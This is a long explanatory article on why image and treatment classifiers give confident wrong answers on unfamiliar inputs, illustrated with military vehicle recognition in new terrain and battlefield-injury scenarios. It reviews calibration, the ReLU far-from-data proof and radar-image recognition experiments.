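# Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs in military targeting and battlefield medicine

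## Two scenarios: a vehicle in the snow and a wound never seen before

Armed forces use machine-learning systems to identify vehicles in images, and developers are building others that recommend treatment for battlefield injuries. Both learn from past examples, either correctly labeled pictures of vehicles or records of injuries with the treatment a clinician judged right. They often do well on new inputs that resemble those examples. When the terrain, vehicle or injury is unfamiliar, they can give a wrong answer and assign it a high probability of being right. Researchers call a difference between a system's training data and the data it is used on *distribution shift*. An input unlike the training data is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD.

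Eric Heim and Cole Frank, of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, describe two such scenarios in the 2025 blog post *Out of Distribution Detection*. In one, a military surveillance system trained to identify specific vehicles in deserts is moved to a snowy mountain region, where it begins to label civilian vehicles as military targets. In the other, a system that diagnoses battlefield injuries is used on a type of wound that was absent from its training, and it confidently recommends a standard treatment that is wrong for that wound.

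Heim and Frank write that these scenarios "aren't hypothetical" and are "the kind of challenges we encounter regularly" in work for the US Department of Defense. They are well placed to know, because SEI helped the department establish the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. The center dates from 2023 and develops methods for assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, according to Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*. But the post names no system, place or incident, and gives no error rates. The work it describes is also largely about checking systems before deployment, so the problems may have come up in testing. The scenarios are therefore informed testimony that this sort of failure occurs, but very weak evidence of how often it does.

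Only the wound scenario mentions confidence. The surveillance system misidentifies vehicles, but the post does not give the probabilities it assigned to those labels. An operator would have reason to treat "military, 45 percent" differently from "military, 98 percent".

### What changes between training and use

A distribution here describes how often each kind of input occurs and which labels go with it. If x is an input, such as an image, p(x) is how common inputs like that are. If y is a label, such as "civilian truck", p(y) is how common that label is. And p(y|x), read "the probability of y given x", is the chance that label y is correct for input x.

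It is hard to define when an input falls outside a distribution. SEI points out that testing whether the input had zero probability of appearing in the training data rarely works, because common statistical distributions such as the bell curve give every value some probability. SEI's post offers two looser criteria. The input may come from a measurably different source, like a child's face shown to a system that learned from adults, or it may be extremely improbable under the training data, like a tank moving at 200 miles per hour.

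The snow is mainly a case of *covariate shift*, in which the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines it as a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays constant. Here p(x) changes because white backgrounds and half-buried wheels are rare in desert pictures and common in mountain ones. The correct label for any given picture stays the same, since a pickup truck under snow is still a pickup truck. The paper's example is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then runs at night. In medical imaging, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists viewing angle, image quality, acquisition method and patient group as things that can vary without changing the diagnosis. A familiar wound that a medic photographs by torchlight would also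 be a case of covariate shift.

The new wound is a case of *semantic shift*, in which the input belongs to a class absent from training. A label that never occurred in the training data now has some probability of being correct, so p(y) has changed.

Researchers formalize semantic shift in different ways. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) notes that a change in p(y) naturally brings a change in p(x). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) instead defines semantic shift as a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays fixed. Hodge and colleagues reserve that formula for what they call concept shift, where the meaning of a label changes as knowledge advances. Yang and colleagues' version fits the wound best, since a new kind of injury brings new appearances as well as a new label. Concept shift would be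 closer to a revision of medical doctrine, after which the same wound calls for a different treatment.

Real deployments also mix covariate and semantic shift. Wang and colleagues treat them as separate axes but observe that standard tests often change both at once. Hodge and colleagues say that a change of context can produce either or both. A move from desert to mountains might bring snow, and also tracked snow vehicles that no desert collection contained. Heim and Frank do not say whether the misidentified civilian vehicles were of familiar types, so their first scenario may not be pure covariate shift.

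The distinction matters because it settles what a good system ought to do. For the familiar truck in snow, the right answer is on the system's list, and a better system would find it. If the list has no suitable entry for the new wound, the only good response is to decline and pass the case to someone else. (If the system picks from a list of treatments and one of them happens to suit the new wound, it does have a right answer available, though nothing in its training connects the two.)

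Research on detecting unfamiliar inputs has largely followed this division. According to *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on one such method, OOD detection aims specifically to identify semantic shift, and inputs with only a covariate shift count as familiar because the classifier should be able to handle them. This convention is reasonable for comparing methods, but it means that a detector could fail to flag the snow-covered truck and still be working as designed.

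### A list with no entry for "none of these"

A *closed-set classifier* must choose among the classes in its training data, and most image classifiers are of this kind. Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) shows that a standard network given a photograph from an unknown category still returns whichever known class scores highest. In one of the paper's examples, the network labels a picture of rocks as a baseball. Adding an "other" class helps with the kinds of clutter that developers thought to collect, but they cannot collect examples of every unknown object.

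The probabilities come from a function called *softmax*, which sits at the end of most such networks. Before that step, the network has produced one raw score per class. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. Suppose a network knows three classes and an image receives these scores:

| Class | Raw score | e to that power | Probability |
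|---|---|---|---|
| Military truck | 4 | 54.6 | 0.94 |
| Civilian truck | 1 | 2.7 | 0.05 |
| Car | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The middle column adds up to 58.3, and 54.6 divided by 58.3 is 0.94. Apart from rounding, the three probabilities would sum to one for any image, whether of a military truck, a snowplough or a barn.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, because its probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Subtracting 10 from every score, which gives −6, −9 and −10, leaves the probabilities unchanged. An image could therefore match all of the network's classes very poorly and still get 0.94 for the least poor match. That figure is the probability of the class given that the object belongs to one of the three. A person who reads it simply as the probability that the object is a military truck is assuming that it does belong to one of them, which may no longer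 hold in this terrain.

None of this forces the top probability to be high. With three classes it can be as low as one third, when all three scores are equal. But Bendale and Boult found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs give probabilities close to even, so a simple threshold would miss most of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91 percent. In another of their tests, a classifier of a hundred kinds of object averaged only 56 percent on photographs of scenes. Both figures are too high, since no available answer was right, but an operator would be much more likely to question the lower one.

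### Confidence and calibration

*Confidence* is the probability that a system assigns to its own answer, 0.94 in the example above. For a system that replies in sentences, it can also mean how certain the wording sounds. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8. If the network is well calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. In a perfectly calibrated network, confidence matches accuracy at every confidence level.

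Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort predictions into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. An error of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

Calibration is always relative to some body of data, and may not hold on another. A vehicle classifier could be right on 94 percent of the desert images to which it assigns a confidence of 0.94, but on only 40 percent of the mountain images with the same confidence. The desert result would be sound, but it would be of little use to a commander in the mountains.

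Calibration also holds only on average, as *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) stresses. A system can be calibrated without being able to tell one input from another. If 70 percent of the vehicles in an area are civilian, a program that answers "civilian, 0.7" to every image is perfectly calibrated there but misses every military vehicle.

### Wrong, confidently wrong, and unnoticed

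Discussions of unfamiliar inputs often treat three different failures as one. A system can be wrong, wrong with high confidence, or wrong without anyone noticing, and each failure needs different evidence and different remedies.

An experiment by Lehmann and colleagues separates the first two. They took 16 image-analysis networks, trained a simple classifier on top of each to label overhead images, and then added artificial cloud in five grades. Average accuracy fell from 84 percent on clear images to 34 percent at the middle grade and 15 percent at the heaviest. The heaviest grade covers the whole image, and a human analyst might do no better, but the networks' confidence did not fall to match their accuracy. On clear images the average calibration error was below 0.04, both for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery and for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Under the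 heaviest cloud it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and almost every network was overconfident.

Synthetic clouds over a landscape are only a substitute for snow around a truck. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that several newer vision models tend instead to be underconfident, and that their calibration holds up much better than that of older models when images degrade. Overconfidence under shift is therefore common but not universal. The result may slightly overstate how well the newer models adjust to degraded images. If a model reports 70 percent confidence but is right 85 percent of the time, a fall in accuracy to 70 percent would make it perfectly calibrated without any change in its confidence.

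Whether anyone notices an error depends partly on what people can see besides the model's output. A medic who can see the wound may reject a bad recommendation whatever its stated confidence, while an analyst whose screen shows only the label "military" may accept an answer that the model rated at 50 percent. Conventional software often shows outward signs of trouble, and engineers write monitoring rules that catch crashes and hardware faults. A misclassified truck triggers none of these rules because the program has run correctly. Engineers could monitor the model's own probability instead, but Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that in complex networks this figure does not fully represent uncertainty and so cannot guarantee a warning. Where people check only the doubtful cases, high confidence makes an error harder to notice.

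### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical theory can show that a network will be confident far from its training data under stated conditions, but not how often a real sensor delivers such inputs. Controlled tests on vehicles provide more direct evidence, because an experimenter can change the terrain or withhold a vehicle type and attribute the drop in performance to that change. Tests on medical images can do the same by leaving a condition out of training, although images from civilian clinics differ from those of blast injuries. Language models that recommend treatment need separate tests because they write free text, so the argument about a fixed list of classes does not apply directly, and they may express confidence through tone as much as through a number.

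Records of systems in use, including a 2021 US Air Force test, are the most realistic evidence but the hardest to interpret, because public accounts seldom include the model's confidence or its training data. Tests of detection methods measure how many unfamiliar inputs a system could flag and how many false alarms it would raise. Only experiments on people can show whether supervisors overrule the system when they see a confident wrong answer, with or without a warning beside it.

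## Theory: why a classifier can be sure about something it has never seen

Training adjusts a network until its scores are right on the training examples. It doesn't constrain the scores on other inputs, and the network only has to learn differences between its classes. One class can therefore score far above the rest on an input that belongs to none of them, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, then gives that class a high probability. *GIM* (2020), a paper on another kind of classifier, gives an example using points on a plane that fall into three classes. A standard network assigns high probabilities even in large areas of the plane that contain no training points. When a fourth group of points appears, the network puts it in class 3 with high confidence.

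A proof shows that confidence rises toward certainty outside the training data, while a set of experiments found that predictions there usually became more cautious. These broader results hold under different conditions, and neither fully applies to the car or truck in the snow.

### A proof that confidence rises with distance

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a large family of neural networks, become almost certain of some class as an input moves outward in almost any direction. Each unit in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant called a *bias*. If the result is positive, the unit passes it on; otherwise it outputs zero. The proof has four steps.

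1. For any given input, some units are on and the others are off. While that pattern stays the same, the whole network collapses into one weighted sum per class. The score of class k is v_k · x + a_k, where x is the input as a list of numbers (such as pixel brightnesses), v_k is a list of weights and a_k is a constant.
2. Each on/off pattern applies in one region of the space of possible inputs. The regions have flat sides and no dents, which makes them convex, and there are finitely many of them because the network has finitely many units.
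3. Now multiply the input by a growing number α, which for an image means turning up the brightness. The input moves outward in a straight line. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back to it later, so it must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. The outer regions extend to infinity.
4. In that last region, the gap between the scores of classes k and j is α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j). The second part is fixed, while the first grows in proportion to α. One class therefore pulls ahead of all the others without limit, and softmax drives its probability toward 1.

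The only condition is that no two classes have identical weights in a region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it.

With two classes, a gap of d between their scores gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−d). Suppose the gap is 1 at some distance from the origin and grows in proportion to distance. Confidence is 0.73 at that point, 0.95 at three times the distance, where the gap is 3, and 0.99995 at ten times the distance. Confidence rises because the network extends a straight line, even though no training example lies near these points.

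Some classifiers become less confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose scores depend on how close an input is to individual training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probability there. So confident extrapolation depends on the classifier's design.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, as the researchers acknowledge, because pixel values have a maximum and an image cannot move outward forever. To measure how far an image must move before a network becomes confident, they multiplied images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9 percent. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 28.1 for a classifier of house numbers. They then forced the images back into the valid range. In each of the four normally trained networks, at least 98.7 percent of these images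 still had a confidence above 95 percent. In four others, which the researchers had trained to give low confidence to noise, the share ranged from 0 to about 50 percent. Many valid images can therefore make a normally trained network confident in a meaningless answer, but the researchers found these by deliberate search, and a camera in the field is unlikely to produce them.

The effect was milder with ordinary images from unrelated collections. A classifier for ten kinds of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95 percent on its own test images, 80 percent on images of house numbers, and 74 percent on pictures of classrooms. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar images but stayed far above the 10 percent that an even spread over ten classes would give.

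It is less clear how far the theorem extends to current networks, many of which use smoother functions in place of ReLU. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) warns that the proof does not automatically carry over to them, although the network it measured with one such function also diverged in both directions. A more important exception is layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size for each input. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker et al., 2024) points out that this keeps the final scores within bounds, so the gap between classes cannot grow forever. Batch normalization, which uses averages from the training data instead, gives no such protection. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that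 in infinitely wide networks, a single layer normalization is enough to bound the output.

Transformers, the design behind most current language models and many vision models, routinely use layer normalization, so the theorem in its original form does not cover them. But bounded scores can still produce high confidence. If the scores of two classes can differ by at most 10, the network can reach a confidence of 0.99995.

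Two other methods partly help networks without that step. A Bayesian network averages over many plausible sets of weights. According to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), its confidence in a two-class problem settles at a constant below 1, which may still be well above 0.5. Rashid and colleagues add a "none of these" class whose score grows with the square of the network's internal signals, so that it eventually exceeds the score of every ordinary class. That guarantee also applies only to inputs very far from the training data. For nearer inputs, their method depends on examples of unfamiliar data that developers have collected.

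### Experiments in which predictions became cautious

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly the opposite. In most tests, as inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted toward one constant answer, which was roughly the best answer possible without using the input. For a classifier, that answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. If half the training images show military vehicles and half show civilian ones, predictions drift toward 0.5 for each.

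The tests covered eight datasets, including photographs of objects, skin images, faces and product reviews, and used three training objectives and both convolutional networks and transformers. The shifts included artificial ones, such as blur and noise, and natural ones, such as a change from photographs to sketches or subtypes of a familiar class that were missing from the training data. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a separate, simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily this classifier could do so, the closer the main network's predictions came to the constant.

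They also found a plausible mechanism. The layers of a trained network amplify the patterns that its training inputs contain. An unfamiliar input contains less of those patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends largely on the biases, which are the same for every input. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the class shares. The shrinkage appeared in small networks for digits and objects, and in a larger one for ImageNet, a big collection of labeled photographs.

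This is only partly reassuring. The constant is cautious if the classes are balanced, but if 90 percent of a training set shows military vehicles, perhaps because developers mostly collected those pictures, the prediction for a completely unfamiliar input would drift toward "military, 0.9". Kang and colleagues also note that an ordinary classifier still picks a class, however even its probabilities become.

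Predictions did not always drift toward the constant. Images that the researchers had altered to fool a digit classifier produced stronger internal signals than normal digits did, and predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces in an age-estimation test, although blurring the faces had produced the usual drift. The model's age estimates rose with the noise, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. They say they cannot yet specify when the drift will occur or how strong it will be.

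### When each result applies

The two results can both be true of the same network because they concern different ways an input can be far from the training data. Hein and colleagues increase the size of the input without limit. Kang and colleagues' experiments keep inputs within the normal range of pixel values or words and make only their content unfamiliar. Their theoretical analysis also assumes inputs of limited size. In the simplified networks it covers, doubling an input doubles the output, so enough scaling would turn even a faint signal from an unfamiliar input into a large score.

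Rashid and colleagues show both effects in one small example with two classes of points on a plane. They trained a network to be unsure about some extra points outside the two classes. Its confidence fell just beyond the training data but was high again much farther out.

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that when a classifier takes only a few input values, inputs far from the training data fall into regions of high confidence. Deep image classifiers, which take many input values, behave differently because they filter for features useful for their own task, and unrelated images mostly lack these features. For example, a small network trained on three handwritten digits reliably gave low confidence to pictures of clothing.

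Kang and colleagues' experiments are therefore probably the better guide for images, at least when the picture has little in common with anything in the training data. The theorem is more relevant to systems that work from a short list of measurements. In SEI's example, a tank speed of 200 miles per hour is far outside the training range, and a sensor fault can easily produce such a reading. A similar problem could arise in a treatment model that takes a casualty's heart rate and blood chemistry as inputs, if it was trained on patients with much less severe injuries.

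### An unfamiliar vehicle with a familiar feature

A civilian car on snow is hardly a remote input. It has wheels, windows and edges, and it may share with military vehicles exactly the feature on which the classifier relies. An invented example shows what can happen. Suppose a classifier computes

score = 4 × (contrast with the ground) + 1 × (military shape) − 2

and converts the score to a probability of "military" with the two-class formula above. Both features run from 0 to 1 in the desert training pictures, where the military vehicles were dark green and stood out against the sand, while the civilian ones were pale with dust.

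| Vehicle | Contrast | Shape | Score | Probability of "military" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian car, desert | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Military truck, desert | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Dark civilian car, snow | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| White military truck, snow | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |

The classifier does well in the desert but fails in the snow, where it labels a dark civilian car military with a confidence of 0.88 and a white military truck civilian with a confidence of 0.73.

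If we swap the two weights, so that shape counts for 4 and contrast for 1, the desert results stay exactly the same, because the two features always occur together there. No test on these desert pictures could therefore distinguish the two classifiers, but only the new one does well in the snow, where it gives the dark car 0.27 and the white truck 0.88.

Neither general result describes this error well. The car is not far from the training data, since a contrast of 1 and a shape of 0 both occurred in the desert, though never in the same vehicle. Its signal also doesn't fade inside the network, because it strongly activates a feature that the network uses. (A black car on fresh snow might have a contrast of 1.5, higher than anything in the desert. Its score would be 4 and its probability 0.98, so the theorem's straight-line growth can appear at a contrast that a camera could actually record.)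 A detector of unfamiliar inputs that relied on the same features could miss the car for the same reason. New types of wounds can pose the same problem, since they may bleed and discolor the skin much as known types do.

Some experimental results fit this account. The age estimates that rose with speckled noise are one example, if the wrinkle explanation is right. Hein and colleagues' digit classifier is another. Its average confidence was 82 percent on handwritten letters, 65 percent on pictures of clothing and 49 percent on grayscale photographs of objects and animals. Its confidence in wrong answers was higher for images that looked more like digits, although a few letters, such as O and I, can pass for digits. Researchers have also measured how much radar classifiers rely on the background behind a vehicle.

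Confidence may also stay high because a network's features barely change when the image does. In the satellite and aerial tests by Lehmann and colleagues, networks pretrained on overhead imagery had more stable features under cloud, noise and blur than networks pretrained on everyday photographs. Their stability averaged about 0.82, against 0.61 for the others, on a scale where 1 means the overall arrangement of the features is unchanged. By the study's count, they also made confident errors on 14 percent of images, against 6 percent for the others. This is only a correlation, and one network, Panopticon, had stable features and the least overconfidence of all.

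Theory of this kind shows that confident errors are possible and how they arise, but it cannot predict how often a particular system will make them. That rate depends on which features the system learned in training and how often the new terrain produces the misleading combination. The example assumed which features were learned, but nobody can determine them from the design of a real network with millions of weights, so researchers have to measure the error rate.

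### Why good calibration does not carry over

The invented classifier could also be perfectly calibrated in the desert. Its probabilities would match the facts there, apart from rounding, if 12 percent of vehicles with low contrast and no visible military shape were military, and 95 percent of those with high contrast and a visible military shape. In the mountains, it labels every dark car on snow "military" with probability 0.88, and if all of those cars are civilian, it is wrong every time. The desert pictures contained no dark cars on snow, so they could not test that answer.

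Developers usually correct poor calibration with *temperature scaling*. They divide every score by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. They choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of held-out examples. A T above 1 lowers all confidences, and a T below 1 raises them. If the held-out examples come from the desert, where the classifier is already calibrated, the best T is 1, which leaves every confidence unchanged.

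A developer who knew about the snow in advance could choose a higher temperature. With T = 10, the probability of "military" for the dark car falls from 0.88 to 0.55. But the probability for the military truck in the desert also falls, from 0.95 to 0.57, so the system loses confidence in its correct answer too. The car is still labeled "military", because temperature scaling never changes the predicted class (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*). Temperature scaling also cannot lower the confidence of the snow car relative to the desert truck, because it divides both scores by the same number. A method that used more information about each input might separate them.

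The same reasoning applies to inputs in the outer regions of a ReLU network. Dividing the scores by a fixed temperature T slows the growth of the gap between them but does not stop it. Hein and colleagues point out that rejecting low-confidence answers does not help, because the network's answers to these inputs have high confidence.

### Measurements of calibration under shift

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the networks of the time were overconfident even on familiar data, and proposed temperature scaling to correct this. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed two years later that calibration worsens under distribution shift even where accuracy partly holds up. Both findings concern older models, and later work complicates them.

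The older pattern persists on overhead imagery. Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature on clear images and applied it to images with the middle grade of artificial cloud. The average calibration error went from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on overhead imagery, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the others. Choosing the network that was best calibrated on clear images would not have helped much, because the ranking on clear images had almost no relation to the ranking under cloud. A more elaborate classifier that represents its own uncertainty roughly halved the error under heavy cloud, but tripled it on clear images. Among other types of image damage, motion blur was fairly mild, while sensor noise did more harm than cloud.

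A change of image style can harm calibration as much as bad weather does. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports calibration errors above 0.55 for models trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches of the same objects. A method designed for covariate shift often brought those errors below 0.15, which suggests that the failure of simple temperature scaling does not mean every form of recalibration will fail.

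Roschewitz and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on real shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical, and tested them on changes such as a new scanner, a different tissue stain or another patient population. Models adapted from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and averaging several models helped further. For single models, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated photographs of textures to the data used to choose the temperature, but this often worsened calibration on familiar data. The added images probably push the temperature up, which lowers confidence on every input. That helps where a model is overconfident but harms calibration where its confidence was about right. Confident mistakes can also remain when the average calibration error falls. A single temperature doesn't change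 which class the model predicts, so the snow car would still be classified as military.

Recalibration can worsen calibration on unfamiliar inputs for newer vision models that start out underconfident. Fitting a temperature on familiar photographs raises their confidence, which removes the underconfidence that had helped offset their drop in accuracy under shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* found that under the two heaviest grades of image damage, every recalibration method left EVA, one of the newer models, worse calibrated than no recalibration.

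The same researchers then adapted several models to photographs of skin lesions and degraded those images too. The newer models lost their unusual resistance on these images, and their calibration error rose along with their classification error, as it had in older networks. The researchers conclude that the resistance came mainly from pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures, rather than from the models' design. Radar images of vehicles and photographs of blast wounds are scarce in such collections, so a developer has little reason to expect a newer model to stay well calibrated on either.

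## Controlled tests of vehicle recognition in new terrain

Some of the most careful tests of vehicle recognition in new terrain use radar images. *Synthetic aperture radar*, or SAR, combines echoes from many points along a flight path into an image of the ground. It works at night and through cloud, so it is valuable for military surveillance. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it. The image has no color and often doesn't show the vehicle's complete outline. The grass or soil around the vehicle appears as a speckled texture called *clutter*.

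### Two collections of radar images

Liu, Li and colleagues report in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) that more than half of studies on recognizing objects in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images still use the MSTAR dataset. The dataset, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defense research agency DARPA released in the 1990s, covers ten types of military vehicle. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal (its *depression angle*) and then classifies images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks get about 99 percent right. But most of the public images come from one stretch of grassland, so the test barely changes the terrain.

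Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace it. The dataset covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, which a drone-mounted radar recorded at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees in five scenes: a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The best network scored 96.4 percent when the images were split at random, so that training and test images came from the same scenes.

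The official scene-change test is much harder. Networks train on sandstone and bare soil, then classify vehicles in the city, factory and woodland. Eight networks that use image brightness scored between 12.9 and 33.6 percent. ConvNeXt, a popular image-recognition network, scored 16.5 percent, down from 96.0 percent on the random division. Two networks that also use the phase of the radar signal scored 26.1 and 29.7 percent. Random guessing among 40 types would score 2.5 percent, so a little of what the networks learned carried over to the new scenes.

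Every vehicle in this test is on the networks' list, so this is a harsh case of covariate shift. Buildings and trees cast radar shadows over some vehicles and add their own reflections to others, so the vehicles can look different. In woodland, seven of the eight brightness-based networks scored below 7 percent. Some of those images may not contain enough information for any system or analyst to identify the vehicle.

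### Recognition with the vehicle removed

A network can fail in this way only if it learned something in training that changes in the new scene. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested whether networks learn the background. Shaya trained one ConvNeXt network on images with a square blanked out over each vehicle, a second on the contents of that square alone, and a third on whole images. Each network's test images were masked in the same way as its training images, and each figure below is the average of three runs.

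| Accuracy (percent) | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Surroundings blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, random division | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 |
| ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | 96.8 | 75.6 | 94.7 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 |

On MSTAR, a blank square covered the vehicle and left only a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide, yet the network identified the vehicle correctly in 73.3 percent of images, against 10 percent by chance. On ATRNet-STAR's random division, it was correct in 63.3 percent, 25 times the chance rate. Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always centered, so the position of the blank square might have revealed which vehicle it covered. To check this, Shaya trained a network on the shape of the mask alone, and it scored only 5.2 percent.

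The background is thus a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the thing to be recognized. Schumacher and others had warned about this in MSTAR as early as 2004, as Shaya acknowledges. The new result is that a larger dataset with five scenes has the same problem. The random division of images into training and test sets may be part of the reason. Images of one vehicle from neighboring directions are nearly identical, and random division can put one in the training set and another in the test set. A network could then score well by matching the patch of ground where the vehicle stood.

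These tests show that clutter contains enough information to identify the vehicle, but a network that receives the whole image might not use it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much eight networks relied on clutter in MSTAR images. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, replaced these regions with noise in every combination, and recorded how the score for the correct vehicle changed. They averaged these changes to calculate each region's share of the decision, based on its Shapley value. Clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent. The network with the largest share, a small version of ConvNeXt, also had the highest test accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy on MSTAR would have picked the network that relied most on clutter.

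Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to brightness. The ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness differs between vehicle types but is nearly the same in the training and test images. When they evened out this ratio, clutter accounted for less of the networks' decisions, although the larger networks still used its texture.

Shaya recounts an experiment in which Belloni and colleagues took a classifier trained on whole MSTAR images and tested it on images with the clutter removed. Accuracy dropped from 98 to 33 percent, nearly as far as when they masked the vehicle. Some of that drop probably comes from the blanking, because a vehicle on a blank background is also an unfamiliar input.

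### How much of the failure the background explains

The background reduced accuracy in new scenes. Accuracy on whole images fell from 96.8 percent in the training scenes to 22.8 percent in the new ones, where blanking out the surroundings raised it to 30.8 percent. Accuracy improved in the city, the factory and the woodland. A network that had learned to associate a vehicle with a kind of ground did worse than one that had never received most of the ground. The error on the dark car on snow in the invented example had the same cause.

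But the gain was only 8 points, compared with a loss of 74. Even with the surroundings blanked out, accuracy was 64 points lower in the new scenes than in the training scenes. In this test, the background shortcut had a measurable effect but explained only a small part of the failure.

The background may explain somewhat more than 8 points, because the square that Shaya kept was 80 pixels wide, while the box around a typical vehicle is 45 pixels wide. About two thirds of the "vehicle" picture was therefore still ground. Shadows and reflections from buildings and trees would also remain after the blanking. The training scenes varied little, since nearly four fifths of the images were of sandstone and the rest were of bare soil. Nobody has yet separated these causes, so it would be a mistake to assume that removing the background will make a system work in the mountains.

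### New viewing angles

When an aircraft has to fly higher or stay farther away, it also images vehicles from a new angle. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of ATRNet-STAR's four depression angles, 14 combinations in total, and tested each network at the angles it had not trained on. Each network trained on 230 images per vehicle type, however many angles those images covered.

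Accuracy depended mainly on how far the test angle was from the nearest training angle. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83 and 89 percent on other images from that angle. Accuracy averaged 57 percent at a gap of 15 degrees, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Results at the 15-degree gap ranged from 37 to 73 percent. Networks transferred well between 30 and 45 degrees but badly to 60 degrees, where the best result was 42 percent. Shaya suggests that shadows and reflections change fastest at steep angles, but did not test this.

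Training on more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. At a gap of 15 degrees, networks averaged 57.9 percent with one training angle, 57.5 with two and 56.3 with three. Extra angles might help if the total number of images were larger. Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt network on well over twice as many images, all from 15 degrees. It scored 63 percent at 30 degrees, 45 percent at 45 degrees and 21 percent at 60 degrees, while Shaya's network scored 55, 41 and 22 percent. The two experiments differ in other details, but extra images from the old angle seem to help with nearby angles and not with distant ones.

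### When only some vehicles have images at the new angle

Armed forces keep reference libraries of vehicle images, and these always have gaps. Shaya simulated such a gap. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types had training images from two angles, say 15 and 60 degrees. The other ten had the same number of images, but all from 15 degrees. The network then had to classify vehicles at 60 degrees. Shaya ran this test four times so that every type was among the ten once, and compared the results with those of a network trained without any images from the test angle.

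| Gap between the angles | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten types without them, when thirty others have them | Images of those ten that received the name of one of the thirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30 degrees | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45 degrees | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Adding images of thirty vehicle types made the network worse at recognizing the other ten. At the largest gap, its accuracy on those ten fell from 22.4 to 9.0 percent, and it labeled 89.5 percent of their images as one of the thirty. These mislabeled images made up almost all of its errors on the ten types, compared with about three quarters if it had guessed evenly among all the types.

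Shaya offers a plausible reason. In training, only the thirty types ever appeared from a steep angle, so a steep view became a sign that the vehicle was one of them. Meanwhile the network got 69 percent of the thirty right at that angle. Someone who checked it on those vehicles would conclude that it worked fairly well at 60 degrees and have no warning about the rest. (The radar's angle is always known, so a system could at least refer such cases to an analyst.)

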